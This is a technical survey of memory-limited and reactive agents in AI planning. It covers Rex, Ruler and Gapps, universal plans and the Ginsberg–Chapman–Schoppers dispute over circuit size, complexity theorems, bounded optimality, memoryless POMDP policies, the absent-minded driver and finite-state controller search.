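Limited memory affects which states of knowledge can arise. Fagin and colleagues imagine two robots, Alice and Bob, that observe an environment and then exchange honest messages. Alice does not know whether p is true, but is sure that Bob knows p if it is true, and that Bob does not know p is false if it is false. S5 permits this, but it cannot happen if neither robot ever forgets and p is a fact of nature with no effect on the messages. If p were false, Bob could report not knowing p, and Alice would conclude that p is false, although neither robot had any information about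 p beforehand. Since talking alone cannot reveal a fact of nature, p must be true. Alice could work that out, which contradicts the assumption that Alice does not know whether p is true.

The situation can arise if Alice knows that Bob never forgets p but may forget its negation. Bob first reports that he knows whether p is true, and later reports that he does not know that p is false. Alice cannot tell whether p is true, or p is false and Bob has forgotten it. An agent that never forgets generally needs unbounded memory, so Fagin and colleagues treat a finite-state machine as the standard example of a machine that forgets.

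### Rex and Ruler

Rosenschein and Kaelbling turned the theory into three programming tools. The lowest-level one, Rex, takes a program written in a Lisp-like style and produces a synchronous digital circuit of gates and delay elements. All recursion happens at compile time, before the robot runs. SRI used Rex on its mobile robot, whose circuit updated its state many times a second.

The other two tools divide the agent into two parts. The perception part holds all the registers and the gates that update them. The action part is combinational and computes the action from the perception part's output. In Mealy machine terms, perception is the starting state and δ, and action is λ.

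Ruler generates the perception half. The designer describes the environment and says what each value v of a location should guarantee about the world. Call that guarantee M(v). For any condition φ, let R(φ) be the most informative available value whose guarantee follows from φ, and let S(φ) be what must be true one step later if φ is true now. If φ₀ describes the start of the run, the circuit follows from the definitions:

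- initial value = R(φ₀)
- next value = R(S(M(u) and M(v))), where u is the present input and v the present value

A short induction proves that the register's guarantee always holds. If the guarantees of u and v hold now, S gives a statement that is true of the next step, and R may drop information from that statement without making it false.

The update follows the same pattern as the Bayesian update for belief states, but with a set of possibilities in place of probabilities. R is the step at which a finite machine loses information, because it must represent whatever follows from the old information with a fixed set of values. The designer picks those values, and the method does not ensure that they are the ones an optimal agent would need.

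Wooldridge's survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994) quotes an example of Kaelbling's. The designer tells Ruler that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The output bit should be on only if the ground is wet. If another input bit is off only when the sun is hidden, a suitable circuit is

wet = rain or (previous wet and not sun)

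which takes one register and three gates. The knowledge about rain and sunshine is no longer present as sentences and survives only in the wiring. The register can safely start at 0, because "off" guarantees nothing. Kleene's robots went overboard because their circuits treated a quiet starting state as evidence about the past, and a Ruler circuit avoids that error if the designer describes the start correctly.

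To find the circuit, Ruler tries to prove statements about the next step from statements about the present one, using rules like those of the logic programming language Prolog. If the designer stops the compiler early, the circuit is still correct but may carry less information. The prototype handled several small examples of tracking and grouping objects. Probabilities were harder because spatial monotonicity fails for them. A condition that is very likely given the value of one register may be very unlikely given the values of two. Rosenschein and Michal Irani, a visiting student, got around this by having the designer state bounds on certain probabilities, and they built a prototype tool on that basis, though this approach is still some way from computing the exact belief state.

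### Gapps

The action half comes from Gapps, a goal compiler that Kaelbling (1988) presented in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*. A goal can be to do something now, to achieve a condition, to maintain one, or a combination of these. The programmer also supplies reduction rules, using each to specify that any step towards one goal is a step towards another.

For the corridor, a single rule is enough. It reduces the goal of getting out to "if at the junction, turn right if the sign read R and otherwise turn left; if not at the junction, go on". Gapps turns each basic action into a pair consisting of a condition and an action, where the condition is at first simply "true". Each "if" adds its test to the conditions in one branch and the negation of the test to those in the other. The result is a program of three pairs:

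| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| junction, and the sign read R | turn right |
| junction, and the sign did not read R | turn left |
| not the junction | go on |

Gapps then builds a chain of gates that outputs the action paired with the first true condition. The action half needs no registers because it gets the result of the test "the sign read R" from the perception half, which stores it in a register. This division doesn't show that the agent as a whole can do without memory.

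For a goal of the form "A or B", Gapps pools the pairs from both programs. For "A and B", it combines every pair from one program with every pair from the other and requires their actions to be compatible, so that one program can steer the wheels while another controls speech. Sometimes no compatible action exists. For example, an agent that must get a hammer and a saw from different rooms cannot walk towards both at once, so the programmer has to add a rule such as "fetch the nearer one first".

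Priorities help with other conflicts. In one of Kaelbling's examples, a robot should avoid crashing, get a block into another room, and avoid bothering people, in that order of importance. If the block is in a corner where the robot cannot push it without hitting a wall, the robot drops the last goal and asks someone to move the block. All the reasoning about goals happens in the compiler, so the running robot only evaluates conditions.

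Kaelbling proved that the compiled program is correct, meaning that every action it allows "leads to" the goal. This guarantee is weak for goals of achievement, because the action need only be consistent with the goal eventually coming true. A corridor agent that stood still forever would meet this condition. Kaelbling saw the problem but found no definition of progress that would work in every domain. Gapps also has no probabilities or scores, so an agent built with it is optimal only if the programmer's rules already describe optimal behaviour.

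In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), Kaelbling and Rosenschein defined goals in terms of knowledge. They gave the agent one fixed top-level goal, N for "Nirvana", and said that x has the goal p if x carries the information that p implies N. Under this definition, merging two states can amount to adopting a subgoal. Suppose a hungry agent knows that the right drawer holds a sandwich and the left one an apple. If a later stage of the circuit uses the same value whether or not the apple is there, the agent has lost the information about the apple at that stage, which is equivalent to committing to the right drawer. The same thing happens when a designer breaks ties to save a register, because the agent can no longer tell that another action would have been just as good.

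They also allowed for planning while the robot runs, which they treated as a kind of perception. A planner with its own registers works in the perception half and outputs a value meaning "no answer yet" until it finds a plan. The action half then carries out the plan's first step. If time runs short, the action half can act without a plan.

### Universal plans

In the textbook *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson called agents without internal state tropistic and agents with it hysteretic. A tropistic agent has one function that sorts environment states into percepts and another that maps each percept to an action, so its policy is memoryless. A hysteretic agent also has a set of internal states and a function that gives the next internal state from the current one and the percept. If that set is finite, the agent is a Mealy machine.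 Nilsson's later chapter *Stimulus–Response Agents* gives an early physical example of a machine without state, Grey Walter's *Machina speculatrix*, a wheeled device with photocells and two vacuum tubes that moved towards moderate light and avoided bright light.

Marcel Schoppers wanted robots to react this immediately without a person programming every reaction. A classical plan is a sequence of actions from one starting state to a goal. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) had a planner start from the goal condition alone and specify a reaction for every situation it could anticipate. Which reactions the robot uses then depends on what happens in the environment, including any sabotage. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines a universal plan as a function from states to operators, which are the planner's descriptions of actions. Such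 a function is a memoryless policy for an agent that sees the whole state.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein showed how Gapps could itself produce universal plans using regression, which works backwards from a goal. For an action a and a condition p, regression gives the weakest condition under which doing a makes p true at the next step. Repeating this finds the situations one action away from the goal, then two, and so on up to a fixed limit.

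Their example has three blocks, a, b and c. The agent starts at time 0, and its goal is to have a on b and b on c by time 2. The compiler returns five pairs. One allows the agent to put a on b if b is on c, both a and b are clear, and it is not yet time 2. Another allows it to put a on the table instead if the blocks are in the same arrangement at time 0, because it will still have time to put a on b. The program has no action for arrangements from which the agent cannot reach the goal in two moves.

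This is probably the closest the programme came to compiling a perfectly rational agent into a circuit. Regression is backward induction for a world in which actions never fail and the only scores are success and failure. Every action the program allows keeps the goal achievable, so the agent can choose any of them and still be optimal. The agent has to see all the blocks and know the time, which requires a clock either inside the agent or where the agent can see it. Kaelbling and Rosenschein recommended planning at run time when the state space was too large to compile exhaustively in this way.

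### Pengi

Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) presented a program that plays a video game by continually deciding what to do now. In the game, as Spector describes it in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, chased by bees that can kill it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide. Pengi's play looks planned, although the program contains no explicit model of the world.

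Chapman explained in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the Pengi program keeps state in its visual system, so the same sensor readings can lead to different actions. Pengi is therefore a hysteretic agent by the textbook's definitions.

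## The dispute over circuit size (1989 to 1996)

A universal plan is practical only if someone can build the circuit that holds it. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg considered how large that circuit would have to be, leaving aside the effort of compiling the plan. He concluded that the number of gates generally grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

### Counting plans and circuits

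Suppose an agent has n binary sensors and a actuators, each either on or off. The sensors distinguish 2ⁿ situations, and in each one the agent chooses among 2ᵃ combinations of actuators, so there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) universal plans. With three sensors and one actuator, there are 256. With 20 sensors and one actuator, the number has more than 315,000 digits.

Ginsberg then counted circuits. A gate with two inputs has four possible input combinations, so there are 16 types of gate. To describe a circuit of g gates, a designer picks a type for each gate and a source for each of the 2g gate inputs and the a actuator lines. Each source is one of the n sensors or one of the g gates. This gives at most

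16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits. A circuit carries out only one plan, so if there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans need more gates. With one actuator, taking logarithms to base 2 gives the condition

2ⁿ ≤ 4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + n)

The smallest g that satisfies it is about 60 for 10 sensors, 31,000 for 20 and 20 million for 30. Slightly smaller circuits can carry out almost none of the plans. With 20 sensors, all the circuits of up to 30,000 gates together carry out fewer than one plan in 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰.

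Ginsberg put the expected number of gates "on the order of" 2ⁿ, which is a little too high. Specifying where a gate's inputs come from takes more bits as the circuit grows, so each gate in a large circuit encodes more of the plan. The number of gates therefore grows roughly as 2ⁿ/n, which is still exponential, and each extra sensor nearly doubles the size of the circuit.

Even approximating a typical plan takes a large circuit. Ginsberg considered a robot that moves 1.5 inches when the exact plan specifies 1.6, and replied that even a circuit with a single output, which decides only whether to act, needs exponentially many gates. Allowing some wrong decisions reduces the number of gates only modestly. By a similar counting argument, a circuit that has to agree with an arbitrary plan in just 90 per cent of situations still needs about 17,000 gates for 20 sensors.

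The argument assumes that the sensors are independent, so that every combination of readings can occur, and that the present readings alone determine the right action. Ginsberg allowed wires to loop back but excluded latches, which are storage elements, and treated the circuit as responding instantly. Under these assumptions a memoryless policy is optimal. The argument shows that the circuit for such a policy may be enormous, but not that the agent needs internal state.

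One of Ginsberg's own examples fits these assumptions badly. An agent is trying to stack two blocks, but a baby keeps moving the first one away. After the second time, a sensible agent might carry both blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. Ginsberg used the example to show that the right action can depend on many sensors, including any that indicate whose baby it is. But the change of tactic also depends on what the baby has already done, which the agent may not be able to tell from its current sensor readings.

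Ginsberg noticed that his argument might also count against planners, since a computer running a planner is itself a collection of gates. He replied that people can often work out what to do, and that machines could presumably copy their methods, but he called this answer delicate. The difficulty is real, because a similar counting argument applies to programs. Most plans for 20 sensors and one actuator take about a million bits, or 128 kilobytes, to specify, however long the program runs. Computing actions at run time therefore saves space only when the plan has some regularity, and the replies to Ginsberg concentrated on whether plans for real tasks do.

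### Blockhead and the fruitcake

Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9!, or 362,880, possible arrangements. Nils Nilsson had built a universal plan for the task, but it relied on special sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move first to clear another. Ginsberg was not surprised that a plan with such sensors could be small. In chess, moving one piece by a square can completely change the best move, and Ginsberg saw no reason to expect a compact circuit for the game.

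Chapman answered that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions. By the same reasoning, vision should need computation exponential in the number of pixels, and business data processing should need computation exponential in the number of records. Neither does, because the functions involved are highly structured. Chapman also pointed out that the argument covers only agents without state, and cited John Tsotsos's work on vision. Without state or constraints on the possible images, visual search takes exponentially many gates, but a small amount of state can reduce this to a number proportional to the number of pixels.

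To illustrate both points, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in one day. It copies the rightmost stack of blocks in view, whatever it spells. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. A central circuit of 152 gates directs a visual system that keeps a few markers, each pointing to a place in the image. The circuit can move a marker by a set distance, to the next object, to another marker's location, or to something with a given property.

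Blockhead starts by putting a marker on any block. It moves the marker down to the bottom of that pile and then jumps right until it can go no further, which takes it to the bottom of the stack to copy. It reads the label there and finds another block with the same label. A second marker stays on this matching block while a third climbs to the top of the pile above it. If the second and third markers are on different blocks, Blockhead puts the top block on the table and checks again. Once the matching block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the copy, moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process. It stops when the first marker reaches empty space.

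The markers are most of Blockhead's internal state. They let one small circuit process the blocks one at a time, so it doesn't need separate gates for each arrangement. But the task doesn't require this state. A combinational circuit that received every block's position as input could check the new stack from the bottom up, find the first error and choose a move towards correcting it. The number of gates it needs would grow only polynomially with the number of blocks.

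The count of 152 gates also excludes the visual system, which in Chapman's program read the blocks' positions from a data structure instead of an image. Blockhead is still a good counterexample to the claim that an agent facing a huge number of situations needs a huge controller. It does not show that most tasks resemble stacking blocks, and Chapman conceded that Pengi, the video-game program with the same architecture, was specific to its domain and could miss new kinds of situation.

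### Plans with variables

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as stored reactions for classes of situations. Storing reactions takes space but saves time when the agent has to act, and Schoppers was willing to use more space than Ginsberg was. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, found some common ground in a distinction between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He had never objected to preparing for likely contingencies.

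Five years later, Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, rejected the assumption of independent sensors and estimated size from the number w of world states that can occur. For large w, the size of the average plan then grows at most in proportion to w/log w. This equals Ginsberg's 2ⁿ/n if all 2ⁿ combinations of n sensor readings can occur, but is far smaller if only a few can.

A world of N blocks has about Nᴺ states, so the revised estimate of w/log w is still very large, but Schoppers's universal plans grew only as O(N³). For nine blocks, w/log w is about 14 million and N³ is 729, ignoring constant factors. Schoppers attributed the difference to variables. A rule such as "if x is on top of the block you need, put x on the table" covers every block, whereas a plan without variables needs a separate rule for each one.

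Schoppers also gave a general formula. Let each action have p preconditions, of which v introduce a new variable, and let each variable have b possible values. The expected size is then

O((w/log w)^e), where e = 1 / logₚ(p + (b − 1)v)

Without variables, v is 0 and e is 1, so nothing changes. With three preconditions, one new variable and nine possible values, e is about 0.46, which reduces 14 million to about 1,900. But the agent has to find the right value for each variable while it runs. It can use a combinational circuit to test all the values in parallel, which takes extra gates, or it can try them one at a time and keep the current one in a register, much as Blockhead moves a marker. The size of the written plan doesn't include those gates or that register, so it understates the size of the whole agent.

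### What small, fast plans cannot do

The exchange had relied on averages and examples. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) analyzed worst cases and defined precisely what a universal plan must do. In their setting, a state is a list of which basic facts are true, and each action has preconditions and effects on those facts. A sound plan chooses only actions the agent can carry out, and signals success exactly when it reaches the goal. A plan is "acceptance-complete" if it reaches the goal in finitely many steps from every state from which the goal can be reached.

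They proved that such plans always exist if the designer limits only running time or only space:

- A decision tree can store the right action for every state. The agent finds its action quickly by checking each fact once, but the tree may be exponentially large.
- A planner can compute a shortest plan afresh at every step and carry out only the first action. This takes little space but may take exponential time.

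Their main theorem is that, unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses, no fixed polynomial limits on a plan's size and running time allow an acceptance-complete plan for every planning problem and goal. The hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, and complexity theorists widely believe that it does not collapse. The theorem is about the whole class of planning problems, because a single problem has a fixed size and polynomial growth can't be defined for it. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) made this explicit in a revised statement of the theorem in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*.

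The proof encodes 3SAT, a standard hard problem, as a planning problem. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause contains three variables or their negations, so at most 8n³ different clauses are possible. In the planning problem, some actions permanently set a variable to true or false, and others tick off a clause once one of its parts is true. The goal is to have every possible clause ticked. The initial state specifies the formula by leaving its clauses unticked and ticking all the others.

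The agent can therefore reach the goal exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and it never takes more than 8n³ + 2n actions. The actions and the goal are the same for every formula with n variables, so one universal plan has to handle them all. If that plan were small and fast for every n, running it would solve 3SAT with circuits of polynomial size. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had proved in 1982 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse. Allowing variables in the plan does not avoid this result, because it applies to any representation that is both small and fast to use.

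An optimal agent may need a much larger circuit if it must finish a task in the fewest moves than if it only has to finish it. Jonsson and Bäckström cite a 1994 result by Bart Selman that, under a similar assumption, some blocks-world goals have no small, fast universal plan that always uses the fewest moves. This is compatible with Blockhead's success, because Blockhead does not look for the shortest solution. An agent can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the required stacks. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any solution must move each of them at least once, so the agent never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves.

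Another of their examples shows how memory can make up for poor planning. An agent's goal is to make p true, which it could do in one step, but its planner does not always return the shortest plan. Whatever the value of q, the planner returns a plan to flip q and then make p true. An agent that replans at every step carries out only the first action of each plan, so it flips q forever. If it stored the rest of its first plan, it would finish in two steps.

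Later work found similar gaps in MDPs. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs MDPs whose rewards and transitions have small constant-depth circuits, but whose optimal policy is NP-complete to compute. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a broad class of MDPs with equally simple rewards and transitions, in which any constant-depth circuit for the optimal action values must be exponentially large, though a deeper circuit may be much smaller. In both cases the optimal policy needs no information about the past, however hard it is to compute.

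### Trading gates for registers and time

Parity is the simplest case in which a register saves gates. The task is to output 1 if an odd number of the n input bits are 1. One XOR gate does this for two bits, and n − 1 XOR gates do it for n bits. No circuit of two-input gates can use fewer, because the answer depends on every bit and each gate can merge only two signals into one.

If the bits arrive one at a time, a single XOR gate and a one-bit register are enough. The register starts at 0, and at each step the gate combines its value with the new bit and stores the result. After n steps the register holds the parity of the n bits. For 20 bits, this takes one gate and 20 steps, whereas a circuit without a register needs 19 gates but responds at once. The sequential version also works for inputs of any length. But if all the bits arrive together and then disappear, the agent needs more registers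 to hold them until the gate can process them.

Registers can reduce the number of gates by at most a factor of T, where T is the number of steps the sequential circuit runs for each decision. This is because a designer can replace the circuit with T copies of its gates, wiring each copy's results to the next in place of the registers. The result is a combinational circuit with at most T times as many gates. A plan that needs 31,000 gates without storage could run on 1,000 gates with registers, but only by taking at least 31 steps for each decision.

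In an extreme design for 20 sensors and one actuator, the registers hold the entire plan. The designer loads the plan's 1,048,576 answers into a shift register whose last place feeds back into its first. A counter tracks the shifts, and when it matches the sensor readings, the output bit is the answer. The counter and the comparison need fewer than a hundred gates, but the agent may have to wait more than a million steps, and the situation must not change while it waits.

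Because of the same limit, internal state does not get around the 1996 theorem. Jonsson and Bäckström considered giving universal plans some state and described Selman's early results on the idea as not encouraging. In their 3SAT problems, an agent that acts at every step finishes within 8n³ + 2n steps. If it had a small, fast circuit with registers, the designer could unroll those steps into one combinational circuit of polynomial size, and the hierarchy would again collapse.

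To avoid the limit, an agent needs a much longer run or an easier class of problems. Jonsson and colleagues studied problems in which every action can be undone and designed an agent that acts at random until it reaches the goal. The agent also counts its steps so it can eventually report that the goal is probably out of reach. This counter is a small amount of internal state. For 20 basic facts and a confidence of one half, it needs only about 60 bits, but the agent may take around 10¹⁸ steps before giving up.

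### The best program for a given machine

These trade-offs make time part of the agent's problem. Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that perfect rationality is the wrong standard because it selects the best agent function regardless of whether any machine could produce each action in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end would in principle find the right move, but it would run out of time first.

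They proposed choosing among programs instead. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected score of program l running on machine M in a set of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected score at tournament chess, so some program always meets the standard, although finding it may be hopeless.

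Limits on memory can also change which behaviour is best. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham Neyman about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If two players without such limits know how many rounds they will play, betrayal throughout is the only equilibrium. But if both are finite automata whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an essentially cooperative equilibrium.

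For simpler machines, Russell and Subramanian could prove which program is best. Their main example is a mail sorter that has to read each address and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. It has several decision rules, each with a running time and an expected quality. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the single rule with the highest expected quality among those that finish in time. If each second of delay carries a fixed penalty, it runs the single rule with the highest expected quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time.

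When the deadline is uncertain, running several rules in sequence can be better than running just one. Suppose one rule takes 1 second and has quality 0.4, another takes 6 seconds and has quality 0.9, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Either rule alone has an expected value of 0.36. If the sorter runs the quick rule and then the slow one, the quick answer is available from second 1 to second 7 and the better one after that, for an expected value of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.51.

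The address alone determines the right bin, so a sorter that could compute instantly would need no memory. The bounded-optimal sorter needs memory to hold the quick rule's answer while the slow rule runs, and clears it when it dispatches the letter.

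## Agents with no memory or few states (1970 to 2016)

The dispute over universal plans was about the number of gates, but a designer can also limit the number of registers. An agent with no registers has a memoryless policy, and its score can fall below the optimum by any amount, even in a very small environment.

### How far a memoryless policy can fall short

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), using two states that produce the same percept. The agent has two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The two actions swap roles between the states.

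An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step, for a discounted total of R/(1 − γ). A memoryless agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and loses R at every later step. The two totals differ by 2γR/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as R grows. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and −8.

After the first step, the agent earns R if it has just changed its action and loses R if it has repeated it. A memoryless agent that picks one action with probability p changes its action with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The best it can do is therefore to toss a fair coin, for an expected total of 0. An agent with a one-bit register can record its last action and change every time. At worst, it loses 1 on the first step and ends with a total of 8. The percept carries no information, so everything useful in the register comes from the agent's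 own behaviour.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot looking for a printer. It may enter the hall at either of two places that look the same but require different moves. Under any deterministic memoryless policy, the average number of steps to the printer is infinite, because the robot sometimes gets stuck. The best random one goes east with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and otherwise west.

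Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best fixed memoryless policy is NP-hard. A short encoding of the 3SAT problem shows why. Suppose the environment secretly picks one clause of a formula and shows the agent the names of its three variables, one at a time. The agent answers "true" or "false" to each and earns a point if at least one answer satisfies the clause. A fixed memoryless policy has to give the same answer whenever it sees the same name, so it assigns one truth value to each variable. It is certain to earn the point exactly when this assignment satisfies the whole formula.

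This is a worst-case result, and many specific problems are easier. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* reports that Sarsa(λ), a standard learning algorithm, efficiently finds the best fixed memoryless policy for several POMDPs from the literature.

### The absent-minded driver

Randomising helps the robot in the hall but not the agent in the cue-and-corridor task, because the robot may get the same percept several times in one run, while the agent reaches the junction only once. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) made the effect famous with the story of a driver who leaves a bar late at night. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he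 has already passed one.

Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A fair coin yields 1.25. With one bit of memory, the driver would get home every time and receive 4.

Piccione and Rubinstein credit a 1957 paper by Isbell with the general rule that randomising can beat every fixed policy only if the agent may face the same choice more than once in a run without being able to tell. Otherwise each choice probability is used at most once, so the expected score is a linear function of it, and the designer can move it to 0 or 1 without lowering the score. The driver's payoff contains p² because he may use the same p twice.

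The story also contains a puzzle about planning. A driver who follows the best plan reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so at any intersection he should believe that it is the first with probability 0.6. If he now chooses a new p for this intersection and any later one, the expected payoff is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. He would abandon the plan he made at the bar, although his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing that he did not expect.

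In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that the driver faces different considerations when planning and when acting, but that there is no inconsistency. If he chooses only at the present intersection, and takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other, exiting has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, so its expected payoff is also 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and he has no reason to change the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves found that optimal plans are stable if the driver at each intersection counts as a separate decision maker. The dispute is about how to reason with imperfect memory, and both sides can accept that a memoryless driver's highest expected payoff is 4/3.

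### Goals that need memory under full observation

The robot and the driver both lack information about where they are, but some goals require memory even if the agent sees the full state. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) gives an example in which an agent at a central point can go to either of two places, a and b, and then returns to the centre. Its goal is to visit both places infinitely often. A deterministic memoryless policy makes the same choice at the centre every time, so it never visits one of them. An agent with one bit of memory can alternate by recording which place it visited last.

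Howard's theorem about MDPs does not apply here, because it covers discounted sums of rewards, and no such sum can express this goal.

Here the agent can use randomness in place of memory. If it tosses a coin at the centre, it visits both a and b infinitely often with probability one. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger proved more generally in 2004 that, in a finite MDP, if success depends only on which states the agent visits infinitely often, some randomised memoryless policy achieves the highest possible probability of success. But coin tosses work poorly if the agent must alternate strictly between a and b. The chance that ten trips alternate perfectly is 1 in 512, and over an unlimited run it is zero.

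Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka worked out in 2005 which goals never need memory. They studied games on finite graphs in which an agent and an opponent take turns choosing edges. Each edge has a colour, and the goal is a ranking of infinite sequences of colours. Both players have optimal fixed memoryless policies on every such graph exactly when the ranking and its reverse pass two tests, which Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues (2020), in *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory*, explain roughly as follows:

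- The ranking is monotone: if one sequence is better than another, adding the same beginning to both never reverses their order.
- The ranking is selective: mixing two sequences never produces one that is better than both.

The goal of visiting both a and b fails the second test, because always going to a and always going to b both lose, while a mixture of the two wins. The goal of forever repeating the colour the opponent chose first fails the first test, because the better continuation depends on the opponent's first choice. The goal of maximising a discounted sum of rewards passes both tests.

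Bouyer and colleagues extended the theorem to agents with a given finite memory machine. The same tests apply, but only to sequences the machine treats as equivalent. This resembles the Myhill–Nerode theorem, since the machine needs to distinguish pasts only when the difference affects what the agent should do next.

They also give a game that the agent cannot win with finite memory, although both players see the whole graph. The agent and the opponent each control one point on the graph and may loop there, and every move changes a running total. The agent wins if the total grows to infinity or returns to zero infinitely often. It can win by looping at its own point until the total is zero and then handing the move to the opponent. If the opponent stays at the other point forever, the total grows to infinity. Otherwise, the agent keeps bringing it back to zero. A finite machine cannot follow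 this strategy because the opponent can raise the total higher than the machine can count before returning the move. A register machine can win by storing the total in one register.

### Searching for a good controller

A designer who knows that an agent needs some memory can fix the number of states, k, and look for the best finite-state controller of that size. *My Brain is Full* shows that this is equivalent to finding the best memoryless policy in a larger environment, which includes the controller's state. The agent also observes that state, and each action also selects the next one. A k-state controller for the original POMDP is then a memoryless policy for the larger one, so the hardness results for memoryless policies also apply to k-state controllers.

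Eric Hansen's policy iteration (1998) lets the number of states grow instead. Each controller state n has an action aₙ and, for each percept o, a next state n(o). Let αₙ(s) be the expected future score when the controller is in state n and the environment is in state s. Hansen's method first finds these values by solving the linear equations

αₙ(s) = R(s, aₙ) + γ Σ T(s, aₙ, s′) O(s′, aₙ, o) αₙ₍ₒ₎(s′), summed over s′ and o

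The method then considers new controller states, each of which takes one action and afterwards moves to existing states. It keeps the new states that are best for some belief. If one of these is at least as good as an old state whatever the environment's state, it replaces the old state. Otherwise, the method adds it to the controller. The method also removes old states that have become useless and then repeats the process.

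For example, in the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.9, these steps can start from a controller with a single state that always listens. That state has a value of −10 wherever the tiger is.

1. The first round adds a state that opens the right door and then goes back to listening. It is worth 1 if the tiger is on the left and −109 if it is on the right, so it cannot replace the listening state. The method also adds its mirror image, which opens the left door.
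2. The second round adds a state that listens, opens the right door after a sound from the left, and otherwise goes back to plain listening. It is worth about −1.6 or −23.4, depending on where the tiger is. Its mirror image joins it.
3. The third round finds a state that listens and then moves to one of the two states from the second round, according to the sound. This is worth about −5.4 wherever the tiger is, so it replaces the original listening state.

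The third round also adds other states, but an agent that starts in the replacement state uses only five. Like Kaelbling and colleagues' plan graph, it opens a door once it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. When the method solves the equations again, the value of starting in the replacement state rises to about 8.5.

Hansen proved that the method gets within any chosen margin of the optimum after finitely many rounds, but the controller may become very large. A variant, bounded policy iteration, keeps the number of states fixed, allows random choices of action and next state, and uses a linear program to look for better probabilities. It can get stuck on a controller that no change to a single state will improve. *Algorithms for stochastic finite memory control of partially observable systems* simplifies the linear program and adds a search for the best new state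 to include.

### How hard the search is

The difficulty of finding the best policy depends on what the policy may use. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, collected the known results and added those for random policies. The problem in each case is to decide whether any policy of the given kind reaches a target score:

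| Available to the policy | Fixed choices | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, not even the percept | easy | NP-hard |
| present percept | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| percept and a limited number of states | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| whole history, for a limited number of steps | NP-complete or PSPACE-complete | no advantage over fixed choices |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. If a fixed policy receives no observations, the designer can find the best one by testing each action in turn. Letting a "blind" agent like this randomise can raise its score considerably, but makes the best policy hard to find.

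The proof uses a task much like the two-state example of Singh and colleagues. At each step, an agent names a corner of a cube and receives a penalty if that corner is the same as the last one or shares an edge with it. At most four corners of a cube can be chosen so that no two share an edge. A blind agent does best by picking among four such corners with equal probability, so it receives a penalty only when it repeats a corner, a quarter of the time. On other graphs, finding the best probabilities likewise gives the size of the largest set of points with no two joined by an edge, and computing that size is NP-hard. An agent with one bit of memory can avoid both the penalties and the search for the best probabilities by alternating between two opposite corners.

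Random policies add another difficulty because the best probabilities may be irrational, as they are for the robot looking for the printer. Vlassis and colleagues showed that finding the best random blind policy is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given whole number, a problem not known to be in NP.

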